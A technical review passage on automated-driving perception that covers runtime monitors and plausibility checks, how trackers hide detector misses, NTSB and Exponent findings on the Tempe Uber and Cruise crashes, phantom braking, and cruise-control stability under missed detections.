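Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, simulated a two-stage design from the supplier Bosch. Radio messages from the other vehicle can trigger partial braking at 4 metres per second squared, but only the car's own sensors can trigger full braking at 9. The triggers differ because the two stages require different safety ratings. According to *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), full emergency braking needs level B on the automotive safety integrity scale, which runs from A to D, while partial braking needs no rating.

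The simulation replayed 925 real crashes at German intersections. With one radar and one camera, full braking alone prevented 36.4% of them, partial braking alone 74.4% and the two stages together 88.3%. Partial braking could begin up to 2 seconds before the predicted collision, and full braking up to 1.25 seconds. When Zimmermann and colleagues applied the 1.25-second limit to both stages, partial braking alone prevented 41.0% of the crashes, so much of its advantage came from starting earlier.

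Late detection explained only 12.6% of the 925 outcomes with full braking alone. In 27.7%, the road was more slippery than the system assumed, and in 14.5%, the system waited too long because the driver could still have steered away. Gentle braking that starts early helps with both. But the simulation assumed that every vehicle sends messages and every message arrives. A tentative camera track is less reliable than that, so the results do not transfer directly to a car that brakes on one.

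The emergency braking model in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) moves from a warning through two levels of partial braking to full braking as the object gets closer, whether or not the detection is certain. A planner can instead use the probability that the object exists. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) describes a planner that considers one manoeuvre for a real vehicle ahead and another for an empty road, and follows a compromise between them until later frames show whether the vehicle is real. This produces a smooth slowdown while the possible vehicle is still far away. Once the car is so close that it must react immediately to stay safe, the planner ignores the probability and treats the vehicle as real.

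## Plausibility checks and monitors: what they expose and what they conceal

Where a temporal filter smooths a doubtful output, a plausibility check tests it against a rule. The check needs no labels, so engineers can run it while the system is in use. Most checks belong to one of four families:

| Family | Example of a rule | Real event that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | An object cannot jump 5 metres in 0.1 seconds, which would be 180 km/h | A motorcycle cuts in 5 metres closer than the car ahead |
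| Continuity | An object should not vanish and return unless something hid it | A pedestrian passes behind a post that the detector does not report |
| Agreement between sensors | Every object in the LiDAR's list should overlap one in the camera's list | Darkness hides a cyclist from the camera only |
| Agreement between models or altered copies | Two detectors, or one detector on an image and a shifted copy, should report the same objects | Only one detector can find a distant pedestrian |

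A failed check shows that two things are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. A check can also pass when both are wrong. *CrossTracker* (2024) describes a tracker that corrects camera and LiDAR tracks against each other. The paper shows a case where both sensors' detectors miss a car at the edge of the field of view, so the tracker has no disagreement to correct.

### A continuity rule in temporal logic

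Temporal logic is a formal notation for statements about time, such as "always" or "in the previous frame". A program can test each new frame against a formula written in it. In slightly simplified notation, the continuity rule that Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) give in *PerceMon* is

∀*a*: (*P*(*a*) > 0.8 ∧ *M*(*a*)) ⇒ ⊖ ∃*b*: (*b* = *a* ∧ *P*(*b*) > 0.7)

where *a* is any object in the current frame, *P* is its confidence score, *M*(*a*) is true if the object is well away from the edges of the image, and ⊖ means "in the previous frame". In words, a confidently detected object in the middle of the image must also have been there one frame earlier, with a score above 0.7.

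The condition *M* exempts objects that have just entered the camera's view. *Visual Explanation by High-Level Abduction* (2017) names occlusion as another legitimate reason for an object to appear or disappear. The formula does not exempt occlusion, so a child who runs out from behind a van would violate the rule.

The rule never raises an alarm for the pedestrian in the ten-frame example because her score never exceeds 0.61. The next table lowers both thresholds to 0.50 and adds a mirrored rule that an object detected in one frame must also appear in the next. A ● marks an alarm.

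| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Original rule | start | | | ● | | | ● | | | |
| Mirrored rule | start | | ● | | ● | | | ● | | |

The original rule raises an alarm only when she returns, so it raises none for the gap that begins in frame 8. The mirrored rule raises one as soon as she disappears, but it would also do so whenever someone walked behind a van. Neither rule raises an alarm in frames 6, 9 or 10, when the detector has already missed her in the previous frame.

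A rule can also cover a longer period. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) requires that once a pedestrian's score exceeds 0.8, it stays at or above 0.7 for the next second.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their rules in a driving simulator and measured the computing time, which was about half a millisecond with ten objects, but not how many errors the rules found. Such rules also depend on a detector and a tracker to supply the objects and their identities. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step by applying temporal logic directly to a model's internal representation of the sensor data. In tests on robots that handle objects, the method's results closely matched what actually happened.

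### Model assertions

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote rules of this kind as programs of at most 60 lines. Their flicker assertion flags an object that disappears and returns within a set time. Another assertion flags objects that appear only briefly, and a third flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily.

They ran these three assertions on night-time street video, using a detector trained on still photographs, and checked 50 random alarms from each. The detector had made an error in 96% of the flicker alarms, 88% of the brief appearances and 100% of the overlaps. The remaining flicker alarms came from errors in the step that links boxes across frames. With 50 alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the 96% figure is about 86% to 99%. These figures measure precision, the share of alarms that were right, and not how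 many errors the assertions missed.

Some of the errors had confidence scores near the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence boxes would have missed them.

Kang and colleagues also used the alarms for retraining. When the detection of a car flickered, a program filled in the missing box from neighbouring frames and treated it as a label, without human help. Training on 1,000 frames, 750 of them with flicker alarms, raised the detector's average precision from 34.4% to 49.9% on the street video. Part of this gain probably came from adapting the detector to one camera at night. They also retrained a camera detector on driving recordings with boxes from LiDAR detections, which raised its average precision from 10.6% to 14.1%. They could not use the flicker assertion there because the recordings had only two labelled frames a second.

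In a follow-up, *Finding Label and Model Errors*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues built a system that learns from data which values are likely, such as a speed of 30 miles an hour rather than 300. It ranked errors with up to twice the precision of the earlier assertions and found labelling errors in 70% of the scenes in a popular driving dataset.

### A lightweight monitor and its blind spots

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) designed the monitor in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* to run on a small processor suitable for safety certification. It combines two checks:

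- The LiDAR check divides the ground around the car into square cells and marks those that contain LiDAR points from obstacles. A reported object with no marked cell under it may be a false positive, and a marked cell outside every reported object may be a miss.
- The history check compares an object's consecutive positions, speeds and headings. It raises an alarm if they imply an acceleration or braking of more than 7 metres per second squared, an impossible turn, or a position that the earlier motion cannot explain.

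The monitor targets position errors of about 1 metre, which can put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb, and speed errors of about 3 metres a second. Buerkle and colleagues inserted errors into a driving simulator's true list of objects. The table shows approximately how large an error had to be for each check to find it reliably, with LiDAR cells half a metre wide.

| Inserted error | LiDAR check | History check |
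|---|---|---|
| Object too far away in every frame | 0.7 m | not found |
| Position wrong in occasional frames | 0.7 m | 0.4 m |
| Speed wrong in every frame | not found | 6 m/s |
| Speed wrong in occasional frames | not found | 2 m/s |

A sudden speed error is easy to detect because it looks like an impossible acceleration. With 0.1 seconds between frames and a measurement uncertainty of 1 metre a second, the smallest detectable error is 7 × 0.1 + √2 × 1, or 2.1 metres a second. A constant speed error causes no apparent acceleration, so the check relies on the mismatch between speed and position. An error of 3 metres a second produces a mismatch of only 0.3 metres per frame, which noise can hide. The monitor therefore misses its target for constant speed errors by a factor of two.

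At a busy intersection, the LiDAR check found only about 90% of position errors even when the errors were large, because some of the affected objects were hidden behind others. It is also poor at detecting errors that place an object too close to the car. Buerkle and colleagues consider these errors harmless because they make the car more cautious, but they don't account for the danger of unnecessary braking.

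The history check's false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. If that limit applies to each object in each frame, 30 objects at 10 frames a second could still cause up to 1.5 false alarms a second.

### Detection and false-alarm rates in newer monitors

Newer monitors try to recognise a miss that breaks no visible rule. The monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, which reads a LiDAR detector's internal activity, can be set to catch more misses at the cost of more false alarms. In their test, 15.25% of frames contained a miss, so 1,000 frames would give these results:

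| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 76 | 203 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 145 | 643 |

At the 95% setting, more than four in five alarms are false, far too many for a car to brake at each one. The detector's highest confidence score did worse than guessing as a warning signal, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores.

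*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the internal state of a YOLOv8 detector with that of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and rejects images for which the two do not match. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images. In images with rain, snow or fog, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor raises the share by setting difficult images aside, so the detector finds no more people than before. A moving car still needs another source of information for steering when the monitor rejects an image.

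A monitor's alarms can flicker too. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a driving model's written reasoning matches its planned path, and applies an M-of-N rule to the alarms. In a test on 92 plans, rules that gave higher precision gave lower recall. Waiting for repeated alarms also delays the response, as it does in track confirmation.

### How later stages conceal a fault

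Suppose a detector finds a car only in every second frame, and the tracker can keep tracking a car through one missed frame. Once the tracker has confirmed the car, it reports the car in every frame. A test of the tracker's output would then give the same result for this detector as for one that never misses.

Gradual deterioration is just as easy to overlook. If misses are independent and the tracker coasts for up to two frames, a confirmed object leaves the output only at the third consecutive miss. Ignoring the time needed to confirm it again, the object is absent from a fraction *p*³ of frames, where *p* is the detector's miss rate. If a software update doubles *p* from 10% to 20%, the share of frames that include the object falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%. The share in which the tracker shows a prediction instead of a detection rises from 9.9% to 19.2%, but a test of the final output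 does not measure this increase.

*Beyond Region Memory* (2026) tracks vocal cords in throat video. On one of two datasets, a tracker found the right position in about 52% of the frames in medium and long gaps where the detector had failed. This is useful to a clinician, but it also means the output no longer shows about half of the detector's failures in those gaps.

Whether a test reveals damage also depends on the score used. *TrackFish3D* (2026) reports a test that randomly deleted 20% of detections in videos of schooling fish and added as many false ones. The number of fish that the tracker lost for most of their tracks was zero, so that measure showed no damage, but the overall tracking score fell by 23.5 percentage points.

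A tracker can also conceal how close a system is to failure. In the safety case of Salvi and colleagues, 14 consecutive missed detections of a stopped vehicle would cause a crash. After eight, the tracker still reports the vehicle just as it would after none, even though six more misses would now cause a crash.

Voting between models can hide a correct detection. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) runs several perception models side by side and excludes any whose output deviates strongly from the others. If two of three models miss a pedestrian in dark clothes, such a vote could exclude the only model that detected the pedestrian.

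### Discarding, holding or passing on a warning

Suppose the tracker is following a car 30 metres ahead, and a tenth of a second later the detector reports a vehicle at 25 metres. The detection breaks the 5-metre rule, either because it is wrong or because a motorcycle has cut in.

| Response | If the detection is wrong | If the motorcycle is real |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the detection | The tracker coasts until the next good detection | The motorcycle is missing from the output, and the car may not brake for it |
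| Hold the last value | The reported distance stays at 30 metres while the real distance changes | The controller receives 30 metres as if it were a new measurement |
| Pass it on with a warning | The car may brake without cause | The car can slow down, if its controller has a rule for doubtful objects |

Holding the last value is the most misleading response to a rejected reading, because it leaves no gap in the signal. If the car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 metres a second, a distance reading held for half a second ends up 5 metres too long.

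Both discarding and holding can also make an early error permanent. If the true distance stays at 25 metres but the first accepted value is 30, a check that allows a change of 2 metres from the last accepted value will reject every correct detection that follows. If the allowance instead grows by 2 metres per frame, the check will accept the correct distance in the third frame after the error.

A warning keeps the information, but it helps only if the controller uses it. A controller that brakes at every warning will also brake for the monitor's false alarms. The warning also needs a separate value for missing data, because otherwise a failed sensor might be mistaken for agreement. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024), a monitor that compares camera and LiDAR object lists shows green for agreement, red for disagreement and black when it receives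 no data.

The right response depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measure a falsely detected object by how much speed the car would lose responding to it, and a missed object by the hardest braking the car would later need. On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They intend the measures for sorting recorded errors, not as proof that a car is safe.

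If there is time, a system can examine a doubtful object again. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) runs a second detector on the parts of the image that matter to the planned manoeuvre. In one example, the car was about to brake hard because of an oversized box around several distant vehicles. The second detector replaced it with a box for each vehicle, and the car kept its speed. A check can also correct a predicted value. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) calculates the radar reflections a predicted vehicle should produce and rotates the prediction if the measured reflections do not match. This made heading estimates about 19% more accurate on 1,192 radar frames.

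### What to log, and what no log reveals

To find out why an object was or wasn't in the output, an investigator needs the detector's output, the result of each check and the tracker's output for the same frame.

| Detector | Check | Tracker | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| object | passed | object | normal operation |
| nothing | did not run | object | the tracker is covering a miss |
| object | failed | nothing | the check removed a false detection or a real object |
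| object | passed | nothing | the track is awaiting confirmation |
| nothing | did not run | nothing | the road is empty, or the detector missed an object |

If the log recorded only failed checks and left out the detector's output, a miss that the tracker covered could look like normal operation. Without the check results, an engineer could not tell a rejected detection from one awaiting confirmation, and might shorten the confirmation period when the check was at fault. The tracker's output is also needed to show what the controller received.

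The last row has two possible explanations, and the system's own logs are not enough to tell which is correct. A safeguard that depends on the detector has the same weakness. *RAMS* (2026) describes a system that switches to a larger, more accurate detector when the small one finds a pedestrian or cyclist. The smallest detector finds only 24.2% of them, so the paper estimates that the safeguard has no effect in about 76% of frames that contain one.

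False detections can also be steady. Aslam and colleagues give the example of a perception system that mistakes a car on a billboard for a real one. The camera may detect the car in every frame with a steady position and a high score, so the detection passes every continuity check. LiDAR can show that the surface is flat, but only if a check compares the detected shape with the LiDAR points.

Aslam and colleagues' system records the raw sensor data and the conflicting outputs whenever a monitor raises an alarm. Steady, plausible errors don't trigger an alarm, so they would be missing from these recordings. To find them, engineers also need to save a random sample of frames without alarms and have people label what was on the road.

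## How changing labels and lost tracks delay braking

A car can fail to brake for a pedestrian even if its sensors detect her in every frame. The software needs her earlier positions to predict whether she will be in the car's way. If it starts a new record of her positions whenever her label changes or it fails to link two detections, it treats someone who has been walking for several seconds as an object that has just appeared.

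### What a new history costs

A single camera or LiDAR detection gives a position but no speed. With more detections, the software can fit a straight line to the positions, and the random error in the speed shrinks as the history grows:

error in speed = (*σ* / Δ*t*) √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1)))

where *σ* is the random error of each position, Δ*t* the time between frames and *n* the number of frames in the history. In the earlier example, with a position error of 0.3 metres and 10 frames a second, the speed error of 4.2 metres a second after two frames falls to 0.95 after five and 0.33 after ten. A pedestrian walks at about 1.4 metres a second, so after two frames the software cannot tell whether she is walking or standing still. If her history restarts every half-second, the estimate never gets much better than the five-frame figure.

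Until the software has a usable estimate of a new object's speed, it has to assume one. Suppose a pedestrian is 3 metres to the left of the car's path and walking towards it, and the car will reach her in 2.5 seconds. By then she will have walked 3.5 metres and be in front of the car. Software that assumes a new object is stationary predicts that the car will pass her with 3 metres to spare.

### The Tempe crash, step by step

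On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle owned by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records in detail what the software did. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour with one operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting but no crosswalk.

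Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then assigned most objects a goal based on their class. For example, it gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. For the remaining objects, the software predicted a path from the goal and the object's earlier positions, but whenever the class changed, it did not use any positions from before the change.

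The last column of the table shows how hard the car would have had to brake to stop before the point of impact. The values are approximations from the recorded speeds and distances, and do not include the time brakes take to respond.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's path | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | 2.0 |
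| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane | 2.8 to 3.9 |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | 4.1 |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path | 8.4 |
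| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path | too late to stop |

The system tracked the pedestrian until the crash, but for about four seconds every path it predicted for her stayed out of the car's lane. For most of that time, moderate braking would have been enough to avoid hitting her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan was no longer possible.

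A steadier label might not have been enough to save her. When the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a few tenths of a second, it predicted that she would continue along the left lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict a path across the road from a person's observed speed, but only if it continually classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

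### One second without braking

Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the software could verify the hazard or calculate another path, and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

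After the delay, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

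Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so 1.2 seconds of braking would have slowed the car by only 3.6 metres a second (8 miles an hour), leaving it travelling at more than 30 miles an hour. The software had already lost most of the time it had to brake by failing to predict that the pedestrian would cross.

The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but both were inactive while Uber's system drove. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize competing commands.

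Volvo simulated its own system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. The simulated car avoided her in 17 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, which suggests that the limits on Uber's braking mattered as well as the late recognition. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

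### Probable cause and contributing factors

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time.

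The investigators named three failings by the company as contributing factors: it assessed risks inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and did too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. They attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. They also listed as factors that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

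The statement of probable cause does not specifically mention the discarded history, the suppressed braking or the disabled Volvo systems. In separate findings, investigators criticised Uber for not managing the risk that its software would misclassify a pedestrian and mispredict her path. They also concluded that testing was more dangerous because the software did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable and because Uber had switched off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them.

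Uber's design made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency, and the company had reason to expect that operators would sometimes be distracted. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 of them breaking its phone policy. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It also reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

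### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with revised software. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer suppresses braking, and it brakes hard even when braking can only reduce the force of an impact. Uber also let braking build up four times as fast, so the car now slows by about 7.2 metres a second (16 miles an hour) in 1.2 seconds, twice as much as before.

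Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to decide which braking commands take priority, so Volvo's emergency braking now stays active. Each vehicle carries two people again, and a camera system sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. The simulation does not show how much the preserved history helped, because the software also classified her correctly and could predict that she would cross. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, compared with 45 before the crash.

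### Breaking the track on purpose

Piazzoni and colleagues designed their track-loss experiment, described earlier, to reproduce the failures in Tempe. Apollo, the driving system they tested, received the crossing pedestrian's position in every frame, but did not brake for her when the probability of losing the link to her earlier detections was near 0.5.

A break probability of 0.5 is so damaging because it leaves few frames with much history. If each link breaks independently with probability *p*, the share of frames with at least five frames of history is (1 − *p*)⁴. This is 66% at *p* = 0.1, 24% at *p* = 0.3 and 6% at *p* = 0.5. Even with five frames, the earlier formula gives only a rough estimate of walking speed.

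Errors in her position mattered much less. In another version of the test, the tracks stayed intact but the measured distance had a random error with a standard deviation of up to 12%. Larger errors made Apollo's behaviour less consistent but had no major effect on safety.

Frequent short losses were also less harmful when the obstacle was a vehicle already in Apollo's lane, because the vehicle's position alone shows that it is in the way. Wrongly treating that vehicle as stationary makes the car brake earlier or harder than necessary, but with a pedestrian who is about to step into the lane, the same error means the car does not brake at all.

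The two tests differed in that only the vehicle, not the pedestrian, was missing from some frames. But the explanation does not depend on this difference, and Piazzoni and colleagues suggest that it may also apply to a vehicle that cuts in from another lane.

### Intermittent tracking in the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted review by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used it to reconstruct the sequence:

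| Seconds before the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 2.0 | The Cruise car drops her track, then classifies and tracks her only intermittently |
| 0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact |
| 0.3 | The car classifies her correctly as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |

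To avoid hitting her, the car would have had to send the braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. Braking later, up to 0.25 seconds before impact, could have made the collision less severe.

It is unclear how much of this half-second delay came from the intermittent tracking. The car finally braked because it detected an occupied space ahead, not because it was tracking a pedestrian there. Koopman argues that it behaved as if it had forgotten a person whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. Exponent instead cites the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor, and concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car accurately detected, classified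 and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. That finding fits the period before the Nissan hit her better than it fits the last two seconds. The evidence that unstable perception delayed braking is therefore weaker for this crash than for the one in Tempe.

Exponent found that the intermittent classification did not contribute to what the car did after the impact, because after a collision the software treats every object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. But the track put the pedestrian in the wrong place, which contributed to the software classifying the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map led the software to reject that position.

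Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the recall affected 950 vehicles, and Cruise said the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

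## Phantom braking and oscillating vehicle control

Phantom braking occurs when a vehicle's automation brakes without an obstacle that requires it. The software falsely detects an obstacle for just long enough to trigger the brakes. This differs from the Tempe crash, in which the software braked too late for a real person whose label it kept changing.

### From a false object to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) when its detector mistakes the shadow of a bridge for a stationary vehicle 80 metres ahead. The detector runs at 10 frames a second and reports the false vehicle in six frames. The tracker confirms an object after three detections in a row and keeps it for up to two frames without a new detection.

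| Time since first detection | Tracker | Brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 s | awaiting confirmation | no command |
| 0.2 s | confirmed, 74 m ahead | command to brake at 6 m/s² |
| 0.3 to 0.5 s | detected | braking |
| 0.6 to 0.7 s | predicted | braking |
| 0.8 s | track deleted | release |

The braking command comes from a collision estimate. The car would reach the false vehicle in 2.5 seconds, and stopping from 30 metres per second within 74 metres requires a deceleration of 30²/(2 × 74), or about 6 metres per second squared. The car brakes for 0.6 seconds and loses up to 3.6 metres per second (8 mph). A third of that loss comes from the tracker's coasting, which keeps a confirmed object through gaps in detection whether the object is real or false.

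The required braking depends heavily on the false object's estimated speed. If the tracker estimated 28 metres a second, like a car ahead in traffic, the required braking would be less than 0.1 metres per second squared.

The rule for releasing the brakes can matter as much as the detection. If the system always brakes for at least 1.5 seconds once it starts, the same six-frame error slows the vehicle by 9 metres a second (20 mph). In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), NHTSA asked the manufacturer Daimler Trucks about such rules, including whether emergency braking has a minimum duration, whether the system can hold the brakes after a complete stop, and whether drivers must fully release the accelerator before they can use it to override the braking.

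### Braking and accelerating in turn

A car can alternate between accelerating and braking when its detection of a real object is intermittent. Suppose adaptive cruise control, which follows the vehicle ahead at a set distance, loses that vehicle from its object list. With no vehicle listed ahead, it accelerates towards the speed the driver selected. When the vehicle reappears on the list, the car is too close and moving too fast, so it brakes.

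If the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² during the gap and then brakes at 3 m/s² until it matches the speed of the car ahead, it loses 1.125*T*² metres of following distance, where *T* is the length of the gap in seconds. It loses less than 5 centimetres in a 0.2-second gap and 4.5 metres in a 2-second gap. Ten 0.2-second gaps lose it about half a metre, a tenth as much as one 2-second gap. The car then has to brake further to restore the distance, and the cycle can start again.

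An end-to-end driving model, which turns camera images directly into a planned path, can cause similar swings without any object list. The controller carries out only the start of each plan before the next one arrives. If two plans are almost equally good, one accelerating at 1 metre per second squared and the other braking at 3, a slight change in the image can switch the model's output from one to the other. Each plan might be acceptable if followed to the end, so a test that scores every plan separately would miss the problem. Penalising differences from the previous plan would reduce the switching but would also delay necessary changes.

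### A stability condition for missed detections

Yan and colleagues used their continuous-time version of the two-state model of misses to analyse adaptive cruise control. The car's state, *x*, consists of the error in following distance and the difference in speed between the car and the vehicle ahead. The controller receives noisy measurements of both while the detector finds the vehicle ahead. During a miss, it receives a less accurate speed difference and only noise in place of the distance error.

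Their condition for stability is that a positive definite matrix *P*(*i*) exists for each mode *i* (detected or missed) such that

*A*(*i*)ᵀ*P*(*i*) + *P*(*i*)*A*(*i*) + Σⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ *P*(*j*) < 0

where *A*(*i*) describes how the car and its controller behave in mode *i*, and *q*ᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from mode *i* to mode *j*. The diagonal term *q*ᵢᵢ is minus the rate of leaving mode *i*. The matrices define a single measure of error, *x*ᵀ*P*(*i*)*x*. The first two terms give its change while the car stays in one mode, and the sum gives the expected change from switching. If the total is negative in both modes, large errors shrink on average and the mean squared error stays bounded. Noise keeps it from reaching zero, and a bounded average does not rule out a collision in a single drive.

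A simpler case shows what the condition depends on. Suppose an error shrinks at a rate of 1 per second while the detector finds the vehicle, and grows at the same rate during a miss. If misses start at a rate *m* and end at a rate *r*, the condition becomes

*m*/(*m* + 2) < 1 − 2/*r*

| Average miss | Average time between misses | Share of time missed | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 2 s | 11% | yes |
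| 0.25 s | 0.33 s | 43% | no |
| 0.63 s | 5 s | 11% | no |

The first and last rows have the same miss rate, but the error grows too much during the longer misses. In this example, the condition fails whenever the average miss lasts half a second or more, no matter how rare misses are.

Yan and colleagues used the switching rates in the first two rows for their simulations. They compared their controller with a rule-based one, a learned one and the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another car. With few misses and a vehicle ahead at constant speed, all four settled at a stable distance over 500 runs, although the learned controller's acceleration was jerky. When the detector missed the vehicle 43% of the time and the vehicle kept changing speed, their controller remained stable but the other three did not, and the simulations included collisions within about seven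 seconds.

Yan and colleagues' controller corrects both the distance and the speed difference while it has a detection. During a miss, it adjusts only to match the other vehicle's speed, so it does not accelerate into a lane that merely appears empty. This requires an estimate of a speed that the detector is not currently measuring. They justify the estimate by assuming that the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, an assumption they deliberately violate in their harder tests. The engineer also has to know the switching rates in advance, and these vary with weather, traffic and light.

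A stable controller can still give a rough ride. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* tests two controllers designed for intermittent detection, this time with a constant bias as well. Both avoided collisions in 200 runs. One met only the stability condition. Its commands swung violently, and it responded to each metre per second of speed difference with about 100 metres per second squared of acceleration or braking, far more than any car can produce. The other also limited a combined measure of error and control effort, and its commands were smooth.

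The intelligent driver model also failed to settle in these tests, although the average missed detection lasted only about 0.03 seconds. A tracker that coasted through such short misses would give an ordinary controller much better input, so the comparison probably overstates how badly a complete vehicle would perform.

### False Speed Reduction

The measure that Kaul and colleagues use for falsely detected objects starts from the braking that each one would call for. In each frame, the required braking is

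*a* = (*v* − *v*_F)² / (2(*R* − (*v* − *v*_F)*t*))

where *v* is the car's speed, *v*_F the speed of the false object, *R* its distance and *t* a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. *False Speed Reduction* (FSR) is the average of *a* multiplied by the duration of the false track, which gives a speed.

For 19 seconds of one recording, a false object stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car moving at about 8 metres a second. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 metres per second squared, but FSR reached 7.2 metres a second (26 km/h). Kaul and colleagues call an FSR of 2.5 metres a second or more critical. They put the limit for false emergency braking in Euro NCAP, a car-safety programme, at about 3.5 metres a second.

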